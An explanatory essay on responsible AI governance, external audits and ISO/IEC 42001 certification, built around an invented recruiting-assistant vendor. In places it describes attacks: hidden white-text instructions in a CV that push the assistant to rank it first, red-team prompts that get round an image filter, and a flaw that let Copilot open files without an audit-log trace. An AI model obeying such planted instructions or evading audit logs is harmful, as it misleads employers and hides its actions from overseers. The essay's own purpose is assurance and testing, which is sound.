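# Responsible AI programmes, external audits and certificates, and what their assurance is worth

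## Who makes the claims, who checks them and what a certificate is

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence make claims about how they handle its risks, and many of them pay outside firms to check those claims. A responsible AI programme is the set of policies, staff, reviews and decision rights a company uses to govern the risks of its own AI. Outside accountants, certification bodies, testing firms and specialist auditors sell reports and certificates on privacy, security, safety and bias. They are selling assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim, based on the word of someone who has examined the evidence. Anyone who acts on an assurance without seeing the evidence is a relying party, such as a hospital that buys software because of its certificate, or the insurer that covers the hospital.

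OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). The White House accord that sets this deadline is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and the companies' control standards are not due until January, after they have chosen their auditors.

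Most buyers deal with smaller firms than these. Take an invented vendor that sells employers a recruiting assistant. The assistant reads job applications, ranks the applicants and answers their questions in a chat window. The vendor did not build the language model inside the product; it rents one from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its brochure makes four claims:

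1. The vendor governs AI responsibly.
2. It protects applicants' data.
3. The assistant resists manipulation, for instance by an applicant who hides a line of white text in a CV telling the assistant to rank that CV first.
4. The assistant's screening is not biased.

### Who asks for assurance, and why they do not look for themselves

The vendor will probably hear first from an employer's procurement department, which wants reasons to choose this product over a rival's and a record showing that it chose carefully. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the standards of care for using the most advanced AI are still unsettled, so a purchase that looks sensible today may look negligent after something goes wrong. An independent assessment on file helps the buyer show that it acted reasonably. Several of these authors work for organisations that test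 AI models, and the paper argues for more auditing, but the point about liability holds for any buyer.

Regulators want to know whether companies comply with the law, but they rarely do the auditing themselves. Insurers need data on risk to set prices, and some have excluded AI harms from their policies altogether. Investors face much the same uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues also describe how honest sellers that spend money on safety compete with companies that make the same claims but spend less. If buyers cannot tell them apart, the extra spending brings the honest sellers no commercial benefit.

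A procurement officer should try the assistant in a demonstration, but a full inspection is harder. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, group the obstacles under trade secrets, security and privacy, and inspectors' limited money and expertise. All of these apply to the recruiting assistant. The vendor cannot give every prospective customer the records of past applicants without breaking its second claim, and few employers have staff who could interpret the test logs. It also would not make sense for two hundred employers to repeat the same examination. One competent examiner, under a duty of confidentiality, can inspect the assistant for all of them, provided they can trust the examiner and understand what the examiner looked at.

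### From the claim to the person who acts on it

Nobody can check the vendor's fourth claim as worded, because "not biased" doesn't specify what counts as bias. Someone must first choose criteria, the written requirements against which an auditor judges a claim. These may come from a law, a published standard, or the contract between vendor and auditor. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) adds two practical conditions. The auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each criterion from the available evidence, and outsiders must be able to read the criteria. All six authors list an affiliation with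 BABL AI, a firm that has audited hiring software in this way.

The choice of criteria can settle an audit's result before the audit begins. Suppose the assistant recommends 40% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. One criterion might require the vendor to calculate and publish both rates every year. Another might require the lower rate to be at least nine-tenths of the higher. A vendor that publishes its rates meets the first criterion but fails the second, because 20% is only half of 40%. The vendor could print "independently audited for bias" in its brochure after either audit.

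An audit's scope is the products, sites, teams, risks and dates it covered. An auditor might examine the ranking of English-language applications between January and June and leave out the chat window. Dates matter more for AI than for most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it while users change how they use it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold.

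The auditor then examines evidence in one of two ways, or a mixture of both. In direct assessment, as Lam and colleagues call it, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the vendor does the testing and the auditor judges whether it was done properly. Lam and colleagues base their own procedure on indirect verification, which costs less when the vendor already has a capable internal team and spares auditors from judging the rigour of their own tests. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. A relying party should find out which method the auditor used, since an auditor who reviewed the vendor's tests may not have tested the system independently.

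The auditor then issues a report or certificate. Lam and colleagues argue that an external audit must reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, because outsiders need something they can act on, whereas a risk assessment can end with an open list of concerns. Even after a pass, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in the vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which two international standards bodies publish jointly. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw the statement.

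Accountants divide this kind of work among three roles, which ICAEW calls the responsible party (here the vendor), the practitioner (the auditor) and the users, who rely on the report. ICAEW accepts an engagement whose only user is the company's own board. A practitioner can also limit the use of a report to particular intended users, each of whom CAMICO, an American insurer of accounting firms, calls a "specified party". An employer that receives a copy from the vendor's sales team should therefore check whom the auditor wrote it for.

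Even a careful reader may expect too much of an audit. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor took on.

### First, second and third parties

ISO and IEC classify checks by the interest of whoever controls them. A first-party check is one a company makes on itself. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer who sends a team to examine a supplier. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

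ISO/IEC class a vendor's internal audit as first-party, not third-party, even if the vendor hires an outside consultant to carry it out, as long as the consultant works on the vendor's behalf and under its control. Similarly, a consultant who examines the vendor for a customer, such as an employer, is doing a second-party check.

Not all writers on AI use these terms in the same way. Cen and Alur reserve "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profit groups, and call an independent firm hired by the company "external". Under the ISO/IEC definition, the hired firm can count as a third party as long as it is independent. This is the usual commercial meaning and the one used here. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "third-party audit" in a brochure who paid for the audit, though it was usually the vendor.

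### Audit, evaluation, certification, attestation, accreditation

Vendors use these five words loosely, sometimes as if they were interchangeable.

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against criteria. Evaluation is a broader term, which Brundage and colleagues apply to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. A tester who reports that the assistant obeyed hidden instructions in 7 of 100 doctored CVs has done an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit if someone set the maximum acceptable number of failures beforehand.

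Certification is a third party's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Often the third party certifies a management system, which is the policies, roles, procedures and records an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. The phrase "ISO-certified" is misleading because ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Separate certification bodies issue them for a fee.

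To accountants, an attestation is a signed opinion on a claim that a company's management has made. SOC 2 reports, which cover a service provider's controls over data, are attestations in this sense. The strongest form is an examination, in which the accountant gathers enough evidence for "reasonable" assurance, a higher degree of confidence than "limited" assurance. ISO/IEC define attestation much more broadly, as any formal statement that someone has demonstrated conformity. This includes a company's statement about itself, which they call a "declaration", so a vendor that "attests" to its own compliance may not have shown its evidence to anyone else.

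Accreditation is a recognised body's confirmation that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditation body does not vouch for the vendor being checked. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, now provides the common framework for accreditation bodies. It took over this role from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and a sister organisation for laboratories.

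### Process evidence and behaviour evidence

Whatever the document is called, its value to someone relying on it depends on whether the auditor examined process evidence or behaviour evidence. Process evidence, such as minutes, approvals and logs, shows that a company follows a procedure. Behaviour evidence shows what an AI system does, either in tests or in records of its use. If a vendor ran a bias test in March, the log entry recording the test is process evidence, and the selection rates it produced are behaviour evidence.

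For comparison, a food manufacturer can obtain a certificate under ISO 22000, the standard for food-safety management systems. Auditors check that the company has identified hazards, put controls in place and made arrangements to recall bad products. In *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, IAF and ISO explain that the certificate does not certify the food itself, rule out product recalls or mean that anyone has verified full compliance with the law. They attach a similar caution to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, whose requirements apply to the management system and not to the products. To learn whether a particular batch of food is contaminated, someone has to test a sample in a laboratory.

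The two sorts of evidence can be related, though. *As clean as they look?*, by Fleetwood, Rahman and colleagues, found an association between the hygiene ratings of restaurants, caterers and shops in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and laboratory tests of food from the same premises. Inspectors score food handling, the condition of the building and their confidence in the management, and the scores combine into a rating from 0 to 5. Laboratory results play no part in the rating, so they are a separate measure.

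Fleetwood and colleagues also review earlier research on outbreaks of illness, where the findings are less consistent. In the Seattle area in the 1980s, restaurants with poor inspection scores were about five times as likely to have an outbreak as those with better scores. In Tennessee in the 1990s, restaurants with outbreaks had the same average scores as restaurants without. Fleetwood and colleagues suggest that the type of germ may explain the difference. The Seattle outbreaks came mostly from toxins in badly heated, cooled or stored food, which good kitchen practice prevents. Good practice is less effective against norovirus, the most common cause of outbreaks in a later Tennessee study. If that is right, a sound procedure is good evidence mainly about the failures it addresses. The vendor's strict rules on who may open an applicant's file would then be some reason to believe its second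 claim, but hardly any reason to believe its third.

Evidence about a system's behaviour also has gaps. Cen and Alur favour testing an AI system by sending it inputs and recording its outputs, because an auditor can attribute the results to the system with certainty. But they accept that such tests cannot show what the developers intended or whether they follow good practice. An auditor who finds equal selection rates in October still does not know whether the vendor will repeat the test when it switches to a new model in November. To judge that, the auditor needs the vendor's procedures and some proof that staff follow them.

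The vendor's four claims call for different mixtures of the two:

| Claim | Check on process | Check on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor governs AI responsibly | Certification of its AI management system | No single test; a record of incidents in deployed products can count for or against the claim |
| It protects applicants' data | An accountant's attestation on its privacy and security controls | Attempts by testers to extract data from the assistant or break into its servers |
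| The assistant resists manipulation | Review of how the vendor tests each new version and fixes faults | Attacks by testers, such as CVs with hidden instructions |
| Its screening is not biased | Review of whether the vendor measures selection rates and acts on them | A bias audit that calculates those rates from test data or real applications |

All four claims also depend on the developer of the frontier model, a company the employer never deals with. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a business that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model as well. The recruiting vendor can attack its own assistant and measure its selection rates, but it has little way to check how the developer trained the model or how well the developer protects the data that passes through the model, so on those points the vendor is itself a relying party.

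## Setting up an internal responsible AI programme

When the recruiting vendor says it governs AI responsibly, it is describing its own internal programme. An outside body can certify that programme, but the vendor has to build it first, and any later auditor will rely largely on the records the vendor kept.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary guide to this work, the AI Risk Management Framework. Its central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four parts. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the company does about the risks. NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist or a fixed sequence. Companies may adopt only the parts they want, so a vendor that says it follows the framework could have adopted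 nearly all of it or very little.

In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's preferred term for AI. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the core recommendations and is meant to be easier to use.

### Principles, an owner and an inventory

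A programme usually starts with a page of principles such as fairness and accountability. These are too general to check a product against, so the company also needs a standard that turns them into requirements. For example, "we treat applicants fairly" might become a rule that no new version of the product goes live until an engineer has compared the selection rates of men and women on the same test applications.

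Microsoft wrote its first Responsible AI Standard in 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on its latest overhaul, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Some requirements apply to every AI model, platform or application the company develops, while others apply only in certain cases, such as agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The record from this step is the standard itself, with dates, approvals and all earlier versions.

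Someone then has to own the programme. NIST asks companies to write down who is responsible for what, and expects senior executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. At a vendor with eighty staff, the owner may be one person who also has another job. The appointment letter should state how much time the owner has for the work and which decisions they can take alone.

The owner's first task is to list the company's AI systems. The vendor's inventory could have five entries, even though it may think of itself as having one AI product: the ranking tool, the chat window, the rented frontier model, a program that transcribes interviews and the coding assistant its engineers use. The frontier model needs its own entry, with a version number, because its developer can change it without asking the vendor. When Microsoft staff plan to deploy another company's AI application, they record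 its intended uses, operating context and known limits in an internal registry.

### Sorting by risk and assessing impact

A company can't examine every system equally closely, so it has to decide which ones need closer review. Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns the requirements that apply to it. Microsoft requires a closer "Sensitive Use" review for uses that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A tool that ranks job applicants would need this review because it could seriously affect their life opportunities.

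The people who answer the sorting questions often want to launch the product. An engineer who writes that the assistant "summarises applications" may get a lighter review than one who writes that it "ranks applicants", though both are describing the same software. The vendor should therefore record the answers, the resulting risk level and who checked the answers. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to its own sorting for a similar reason.

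The next step for the higher-risk systems is an impact assessment, a written account of who could be harmed and how. NIST asks for the likelihood and size of each effect, with evidence from similar systems, public incident reports and people outside the development team. It also asks companies to list the risks they cannot or will not measure. The vendor's assessment might cover applicants with career gaps, applicants writing in their second language, and recruiters who read only the first ten names on the list.

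An assessment is useful if it changes the product. Before releasing Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, Microsoft identified the risk that users would leave out something important, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about a sore calf. So the team designed the product to ask follow-up questions. An auditor reading the vendor's assessment would look for similar links between a risk, a change to the assistant and the person who made the change.

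### Testing and the release decision

NIST wants tests to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, and regular assessments to involve experts who did not build it. Microsoft reports testing its image generator MAI-Image-1 in stages. The team first tested the model without safety filters and found that it could produce some harmful pictures. They switched the filters on, tried prompts designed to get round them, and added more detectors for the doubtful cases. They then ran a public benchmark, followed by a separate check on pictures of children. After that check the team made the filter stricter, and Microsoft acknowledges that it now blocks some harmless pictures too.

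The vendor should keep the same kinds of detail: the test CVs, the version tested, the failures, and the reasons for any compromise. Totals are much less informative. Google's content red team, whose members attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). That figure is evidence of effort, but a buyer can't tell from it how many exercises found a serious fault or delayed a launch.

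Someone must then decide whether to release the product. NIST puts a first go/no-go decision after the mapping stage, before the company has spent much money, and a later one on whether development or deployment should proceed. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications built on the models go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own.

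The decision can also be a limited release. Microsoft gave its office agent, Copilot Cowork, to users in an early-access programme in March 2026 and released it generally in June. A good release record names the version, the evidence, the person who decided, any conditions, anyone who objected, and the risks that remain. NIST wants companies to document the remaining risks for a system's buyers as well as its users, so an employer can reasonably ask the vendor for that list.

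### Monitoring, incidents and the board

After release, the vendor needs to know how the assistant behaves with real applicants. It might calculate selection rates every month, count how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and decide in advance which figures require an investigation. NIST also asks for a way for affected people to report problems and appeal results. Rejected applicants are most likely to notice that something is wrong, but they have no contract with the vendor and may not know its name.

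Audit logs can be incomplete. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. A second logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could check for harm to customers, which a small vendor with only one log could not have done. Microsoft searched more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence of harm, and fixed the fault.

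Before anything goes wrong, the vendor should decide, and tell its staff, who may switch off the ranking outside working hours and who will inform the employers and applicants. Its record of an incident should include the time of the first report, each decision, the fix, and the names of the people it informed. Microsoft has written procedures for 13 kinds of AI incident. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases.

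The last step is reporting to the board. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders regularly brief a board committee, and a council of senior executives holds quarterly oversight meetings. The papers and minutes from such meetings are the record, so their content matters. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed a conduct course in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. A director of the recruiting vendor would learn more from a list of overdue fixes and of releases made against the owner's advice than from that kind of figure.

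### Where the staff sit and what they can stop

Companies can put responsible AI staff in one central team or spread them among the product groups. A central team applies the same rules to every product and does not answer to a manager with a launch date to meet. But it may hear about a product only when the design is finished, and engineers then resent waiting for its reviews. Staff inside a product group can raise a problem in the first week of a project, though the manager they might have to oppose also decides their pay. Microsoft combines the two, with a central Office of Responsible AI and "champions" in the product groups. The recruiting vendor could do the same on a small scale, with one central owner and an engineer on the ranking team who spends a day a week on responsible AI.

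Choosing whether reviewers should advise on releases or decide them is harder. Product teams may talk more openly to an adviser who can't block them, and the executive who gains from the launch remains responsible for it, but that executive can ignore the advice. A reviewer who can stop a release is taken seriously, but teams then have a reason to describe their product in a way that avoids review. Such a reviewer may also block too many releases, because they would be blamed for a harmful release but might not be for a cancelled one.

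Google has bodies of both kinds. Its launch forum approves models, while a council that includes Alphabet directors gives the board and management what Google calls "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term effects of very advanced AI. A workable compromise for the vendor is to let the owner hold any release and let only the chief executive lift the hold, in writing. This leaves the final decision with the chief executive and creates a record that they knew about the hold.

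The company also has to decide whom the owner reports to. The head of product can get changes made quickly but has the most to lose from a delay. The legal department is further from sales and knows the rules, but it may reduce fairness to applicants to whether an applicant could sue, and it may keep findings confidential that an auditor needs to see. The board is the most independent of the three, but directors meet only a few times a year and depend on summaries, so an owner who reports only to them has nobody to settle disputes between meetings. I expect most small vendors would do best if the owner reported day to day to an executive outside product and could go to the board without that executive's permission.

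### Whether companies do what they promise

More organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes overall progress as uneven and slower than the spread of AI. A company can also adopt a policy and ignore it. The most detailed evidence on this comes from promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

The White House's eight voluntary commitments covered subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. A company got 1 if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that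 it had done what the indicator required, and 0 if they didn't.

The researchers collected each company's main documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. All the researchers discussed the rest until they reached a decision. Wang and colleagues plausibly blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. For example, one asks companies to "advance privacy" without saying what would count as doing so.

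The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that signed that September, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something.

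Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run a copy of it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual company scores average 17%.) All 16 got credit for reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models.

One indicator covered the companies' promise to "empower" their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harm. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Both had made the teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process and authorised the teams to block malicious users. OpenAI had the highest total score but did not earn this point, while Inflection earned it with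 a total of 37%. A good overall score for responsible AI may therefore be a poor guide to how much power the people who run the programme have.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. Some companies also have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Wang and colleagues still think most could disclose more, because for each security indicator, at least one company met it publicly.

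High scores also need careful interpretation. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. Meta earned a point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation there. And because nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, we can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify the evidence required and require companies to report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

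### When a company rewrites its own rules

The White House at least wrote down what the companies had agreed to. An internal programme is weaker in this respect because the company chooses the criteria and can change them. Anthropic changed its criteria on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks from its models.

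The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, used "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable enough at a dangerous task, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that version 3.0 removed that language. The new version kept the safeguards already in use but moved some demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

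Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were often inconclusive about whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve. The company also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. And if crossing a threshold triggers a pause, a company has a motive not to admit that its model has crossed it.

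Anthropic replaced the old commitments with promises of a public list of non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but examines the risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to support it on balance. They had never thought a pause very likely. Since its second version, the old policy had contained a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They think it is better to admit the limits of a promise than to leave in place one the company won't honour. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The blogger thezvi is more critical,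 complaining in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements changed "somewhat when inconvenient".

I think the critics' worry matters more for a relying party, even if Anthropic's reasons are sincere. An auditor checking compliance in January 2026 would have used a different text from an auditor checking in March, and the company could have passed both times. In fairness, the old policy did affect the company's conduct while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and the company put the stricter set of safeguards into use in May 2025.

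The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July. Frequent revision isn't necessarily bad when the technology changes this fast. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of several revisions, so outsiders can see which words changed. Few customers of a recruiting vendor would get that much detail about changes to the vendor's policies.

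### Signs that a programme has power

An employer can't attend the vendor's release meetings, but it can ask for records that would be hard to produce if the programme had no power. The most convincing is a dated record of a release being refused or delayed. Suppose the vendor's standard allows the assistant to obey hidden instructions in at most 2 of 100 doctored CVs, and a new version obeys them in 7. The file should show that the owner held the release, the sales director objected, engineers fixed the fault, and the version went live three weeks late after a second test. The vendor can black out customers' names before sharing the file.

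Large companies rarely publish how often their internal reviews end in a refusal. Microsoft reports more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. Its account of those reviews breaks the sensitive cases down by technology and industry but does not give the number that ended in a refusal.

A vendor with no refusals may have engineers who fix problems early. The employer can then ask what else the vendor gave up or delayed because of its reviews. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, declines requests to evaluate individual employees' performance, though some managers would presumably have liked it to do so. The recruiting vendor might have dropped a feature that scored applicants' personalities, or delayed a sale until the customer agreed to have a person read every rejected application.

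The employer should also ask how often the chief executive has lifted one of the owner's holds, and see the written reasons. One or two cases with sensible reasons are no cause for alarm. If the owner has never held anything, or the chief executive has lifted every hold, the power has no effect in practice. Two other useful questions are whether the owner's bonus depends on sales and whether the last person in the job left after a dispute.

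Finally, the employer should compare the dates when the standard changed with the release dates. If the vendor raised its limit from 2 doctored CVs to 10 in the week before launch, the assistant passed because the limit changed. The vendor may have had a good reason, such as a harder set of test CVs, but it should have recorded that reason at the time and had someone outside the product team approve it. A vendor that answers all these requests with its principles and a training completion rate has given the employer almost no reason to believe its first claim.

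## Having an AI management system certified

Most employers will ask the recruiting vendor for a certificate rather than go through its release records. For AI governance, the usual certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Any organisation that provides or uses AI products can apply the standard, so the employer could be certified too.

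### What the standard requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow the same order as those in ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a vendor already certified to either standard can reuse much of its paperwork.

| Clause | Subject | What the recruiting vendor might show |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | The purpose of its AI systems, its role in each, the people they affect, the scope | A document that names the products covered and counts applicants among the people affected |
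| 5. Leadership | Senior managers' commitment, an AI policy, responsibilities | The signed policy and the programme owner's appointment letter |
| 6. Planning | Risk assessment and treatment, impact assessment, objectives, planned changes | A limit on how many doctored CVs may fool the assistant |
| 7. Support | Resources, competence, awareness, communication, control of documents | Training records and old versions of the policy |
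| 8. Operation | Carrying out the assessments and controls planned under clause 6 | The file for each release |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitoring, internal audit, management review | Monthly selection rates and the internal auditor's report |
| 10. Improvement | Correcting failures and removing their causes | The incident log, with the fixes |

Clause 6 contains two assessments that are easy to confuse. In the risk assessment, the company looks for whatever could keep it from meeting its objectives for AI. The impact assessment, as ISO/IEC (2023) define it, covers the effects on individuals, groups and societies. Suppose the assistant ranks too low those applicants who write in their second language. The vendor might never lose a customer over this, since employers seldom learn whom they missed, but the error matters a great deal to those applicants and belongs in the impact assessment.

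Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, on subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and ISO/IEC add that controls do not always have the intended effect. A company can leave out controls it does not need and add its own. It gives its reason for including or excluding each control in a statement of applicability.

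An employer should check which controls the vendor has excluded. The vendor might leave out the controls on the origin of training data because it rents its language model. That would be reasonable for the chat window, but if the vendor's engineers had tuned the ranking on an employer's past hiring decisions, it would have excluded some of the controls most relevant to bias. The certificate gives only the statement's version number, so an employer should ask for the statement itself.

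### From the application to the certificate

Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers management systems of every kind, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, goes through both clause by clause.

The vendor first proposes a scope. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The vendor also states whether it produces AI, provides it to others, uses it, or does several of these.

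The length of the audit depends on these roles and on how many people work with AI. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, has published a table of audit times that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. If 20 of the vendor's 80 staff work with AI, the table gives 4.5 auditor days for a company that only develops or provides AI and 9.5 for one with several roles. For 150 staff working with AI, the figures are 9 and 17.5 days. These totals have to include time for writing the report, so the auditors of a small vendor may spend little more than a week looking at evidence.

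Some companies first pay for a voluntary assessment of whether they are ready for certification. BSI (2025), a British certifier, offers one. With or without it, a company must complete an internal audit and a management review. It can hire an outsider to do the internal audit, but not its certifier, which has to stay independent.

In stage 1, the auditors review how the vendor has designed its management system. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decide whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. According to LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note to its clients, this review also covers connections to anything outside the scope. The auditors report any weaknesses that could count against the vendor later, so the vendor has time to fix them.

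In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff follow the vendor's policies and procedures. They interview people, watch them work and read a sample of the records. If the vendor wants to keep material such as source code or raw data confidential, it must tell the certifier beforehand. The audit goes ahead if the certifier decides that it can still audit the management system adequately. A certificate is therefore not evidence that an outsider has read the vendor's code or looked at applicants' data.

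A failure to meet a requirement is a "nonconformity". Say the vendor released 18 versions in a year and the auditors check six. If one of the six went live without the owner's approval, they would probably record a minor nonconformity. If four did, the approval procedure is hardly working, and the finding would be major. The auditors must cite the requirement and their evidence, but they may not suggest a remedy, since they would then be auditing their own advice.

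The certifier can issue a certificate while a minor nonconformity is still open, provided it has accepted the vendor's plan for correcting it. If the nonconformity is major, the certifier must verify the correction before issuing the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. The person who decides whether to issue the certificate cannot be one of the auditors.

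The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year and for a full renewal audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance audit can skip parts of the management system, but it always covers earlier findings, complaints and changes.

Between visits, the vendor must promptly report changes that could affect whether its management system still meets the standard. Replacing the language model inside the assistant changes the product a great deal, but it may not change the management system. The vendor could switch models the week after an audit and, if it followed its own procedure, might have nothing to report until the next year.

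Outsiders can complain to the certifier, which must then consider whether the certified management system is working. The certifier can visit at short notice and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A rejected applicant could make such a complaint, though few would know that they can.

### How accreditation bodies check certifiers

ANAB, the American accreditation body, includes ISO/IEC 42006 among its requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. The American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies have accredited BSI for this work (BSI, 2026).

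ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires each auditor to have at least four years' full-time experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of AI-related work, and 24 hours of audit training. The team as a whole must know about subjects such as bias, data quality and impact assessment. The certifier may not subcontract the audit to another organisation or sell the client advice on managing AI.

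One year of work with AI is a low requirement for an auditor. Someone with that much experience can probably tell whether the vendor ran the bias test it had planned, but could easily miss that the test used too few CVs to detect a difference. The rules for team leaders are also looser until the end of 2027, with experience of three information security audits accepted in place of three AI audits.

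Accreditation began before ISO/IEC 42006 was final. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditation body approved its first certifier using a draft, then moved the certifier to the published version. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic announced certificates before July 2025, so their initial audits predated the final version.

A buyer should look for the names of both the certifier and the accreditation body. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* names Schellman as the certifier and ANAB as Schellman's accreditation body. Fountain, which sells hiring software, announced its certification in April 2026. It names its certifier, Insight Assurance, but no accreditation body, even though it wrongly says that certification requires "an accredited third party". If anything is unclear, the buyer can write to the certifier. Under NABCB's checklist, certifiers must normally give a certificate's status and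 scope to anyone who asks.

### Reading a scope statement

The scope statement specifies which of a company's activities the auditors covered. For example, the scope in A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, begins broadly, with "All AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions delivered to AAI customers". It includes features that run on other companies' language models.

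The next lines narrow the scope to products hosted in cloud systems that Automation Anywhere manages, so a copy that a customer runs on its own servers appears to fall outside it. The only site listed is the head office in San José, California. The certificate lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, but not "AI producer", the standard's term for a company that develops AI. A careful buyer would ask why, since the scope also mentions "custom homegrown models".

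The certificate is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028. It refers to version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, dated 4 June 2025. A-LIGN states in the small print that the certificate does not imply that the company's products or services are certified.

Large companies usually describe their scope on their websites, and the descriptions vary in detail:

- AWS named four services in November 2024: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Rekognition, its service for analysing images and faces, was not among them.
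- Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Its image generator, MAI-Image-1, is not on that list.
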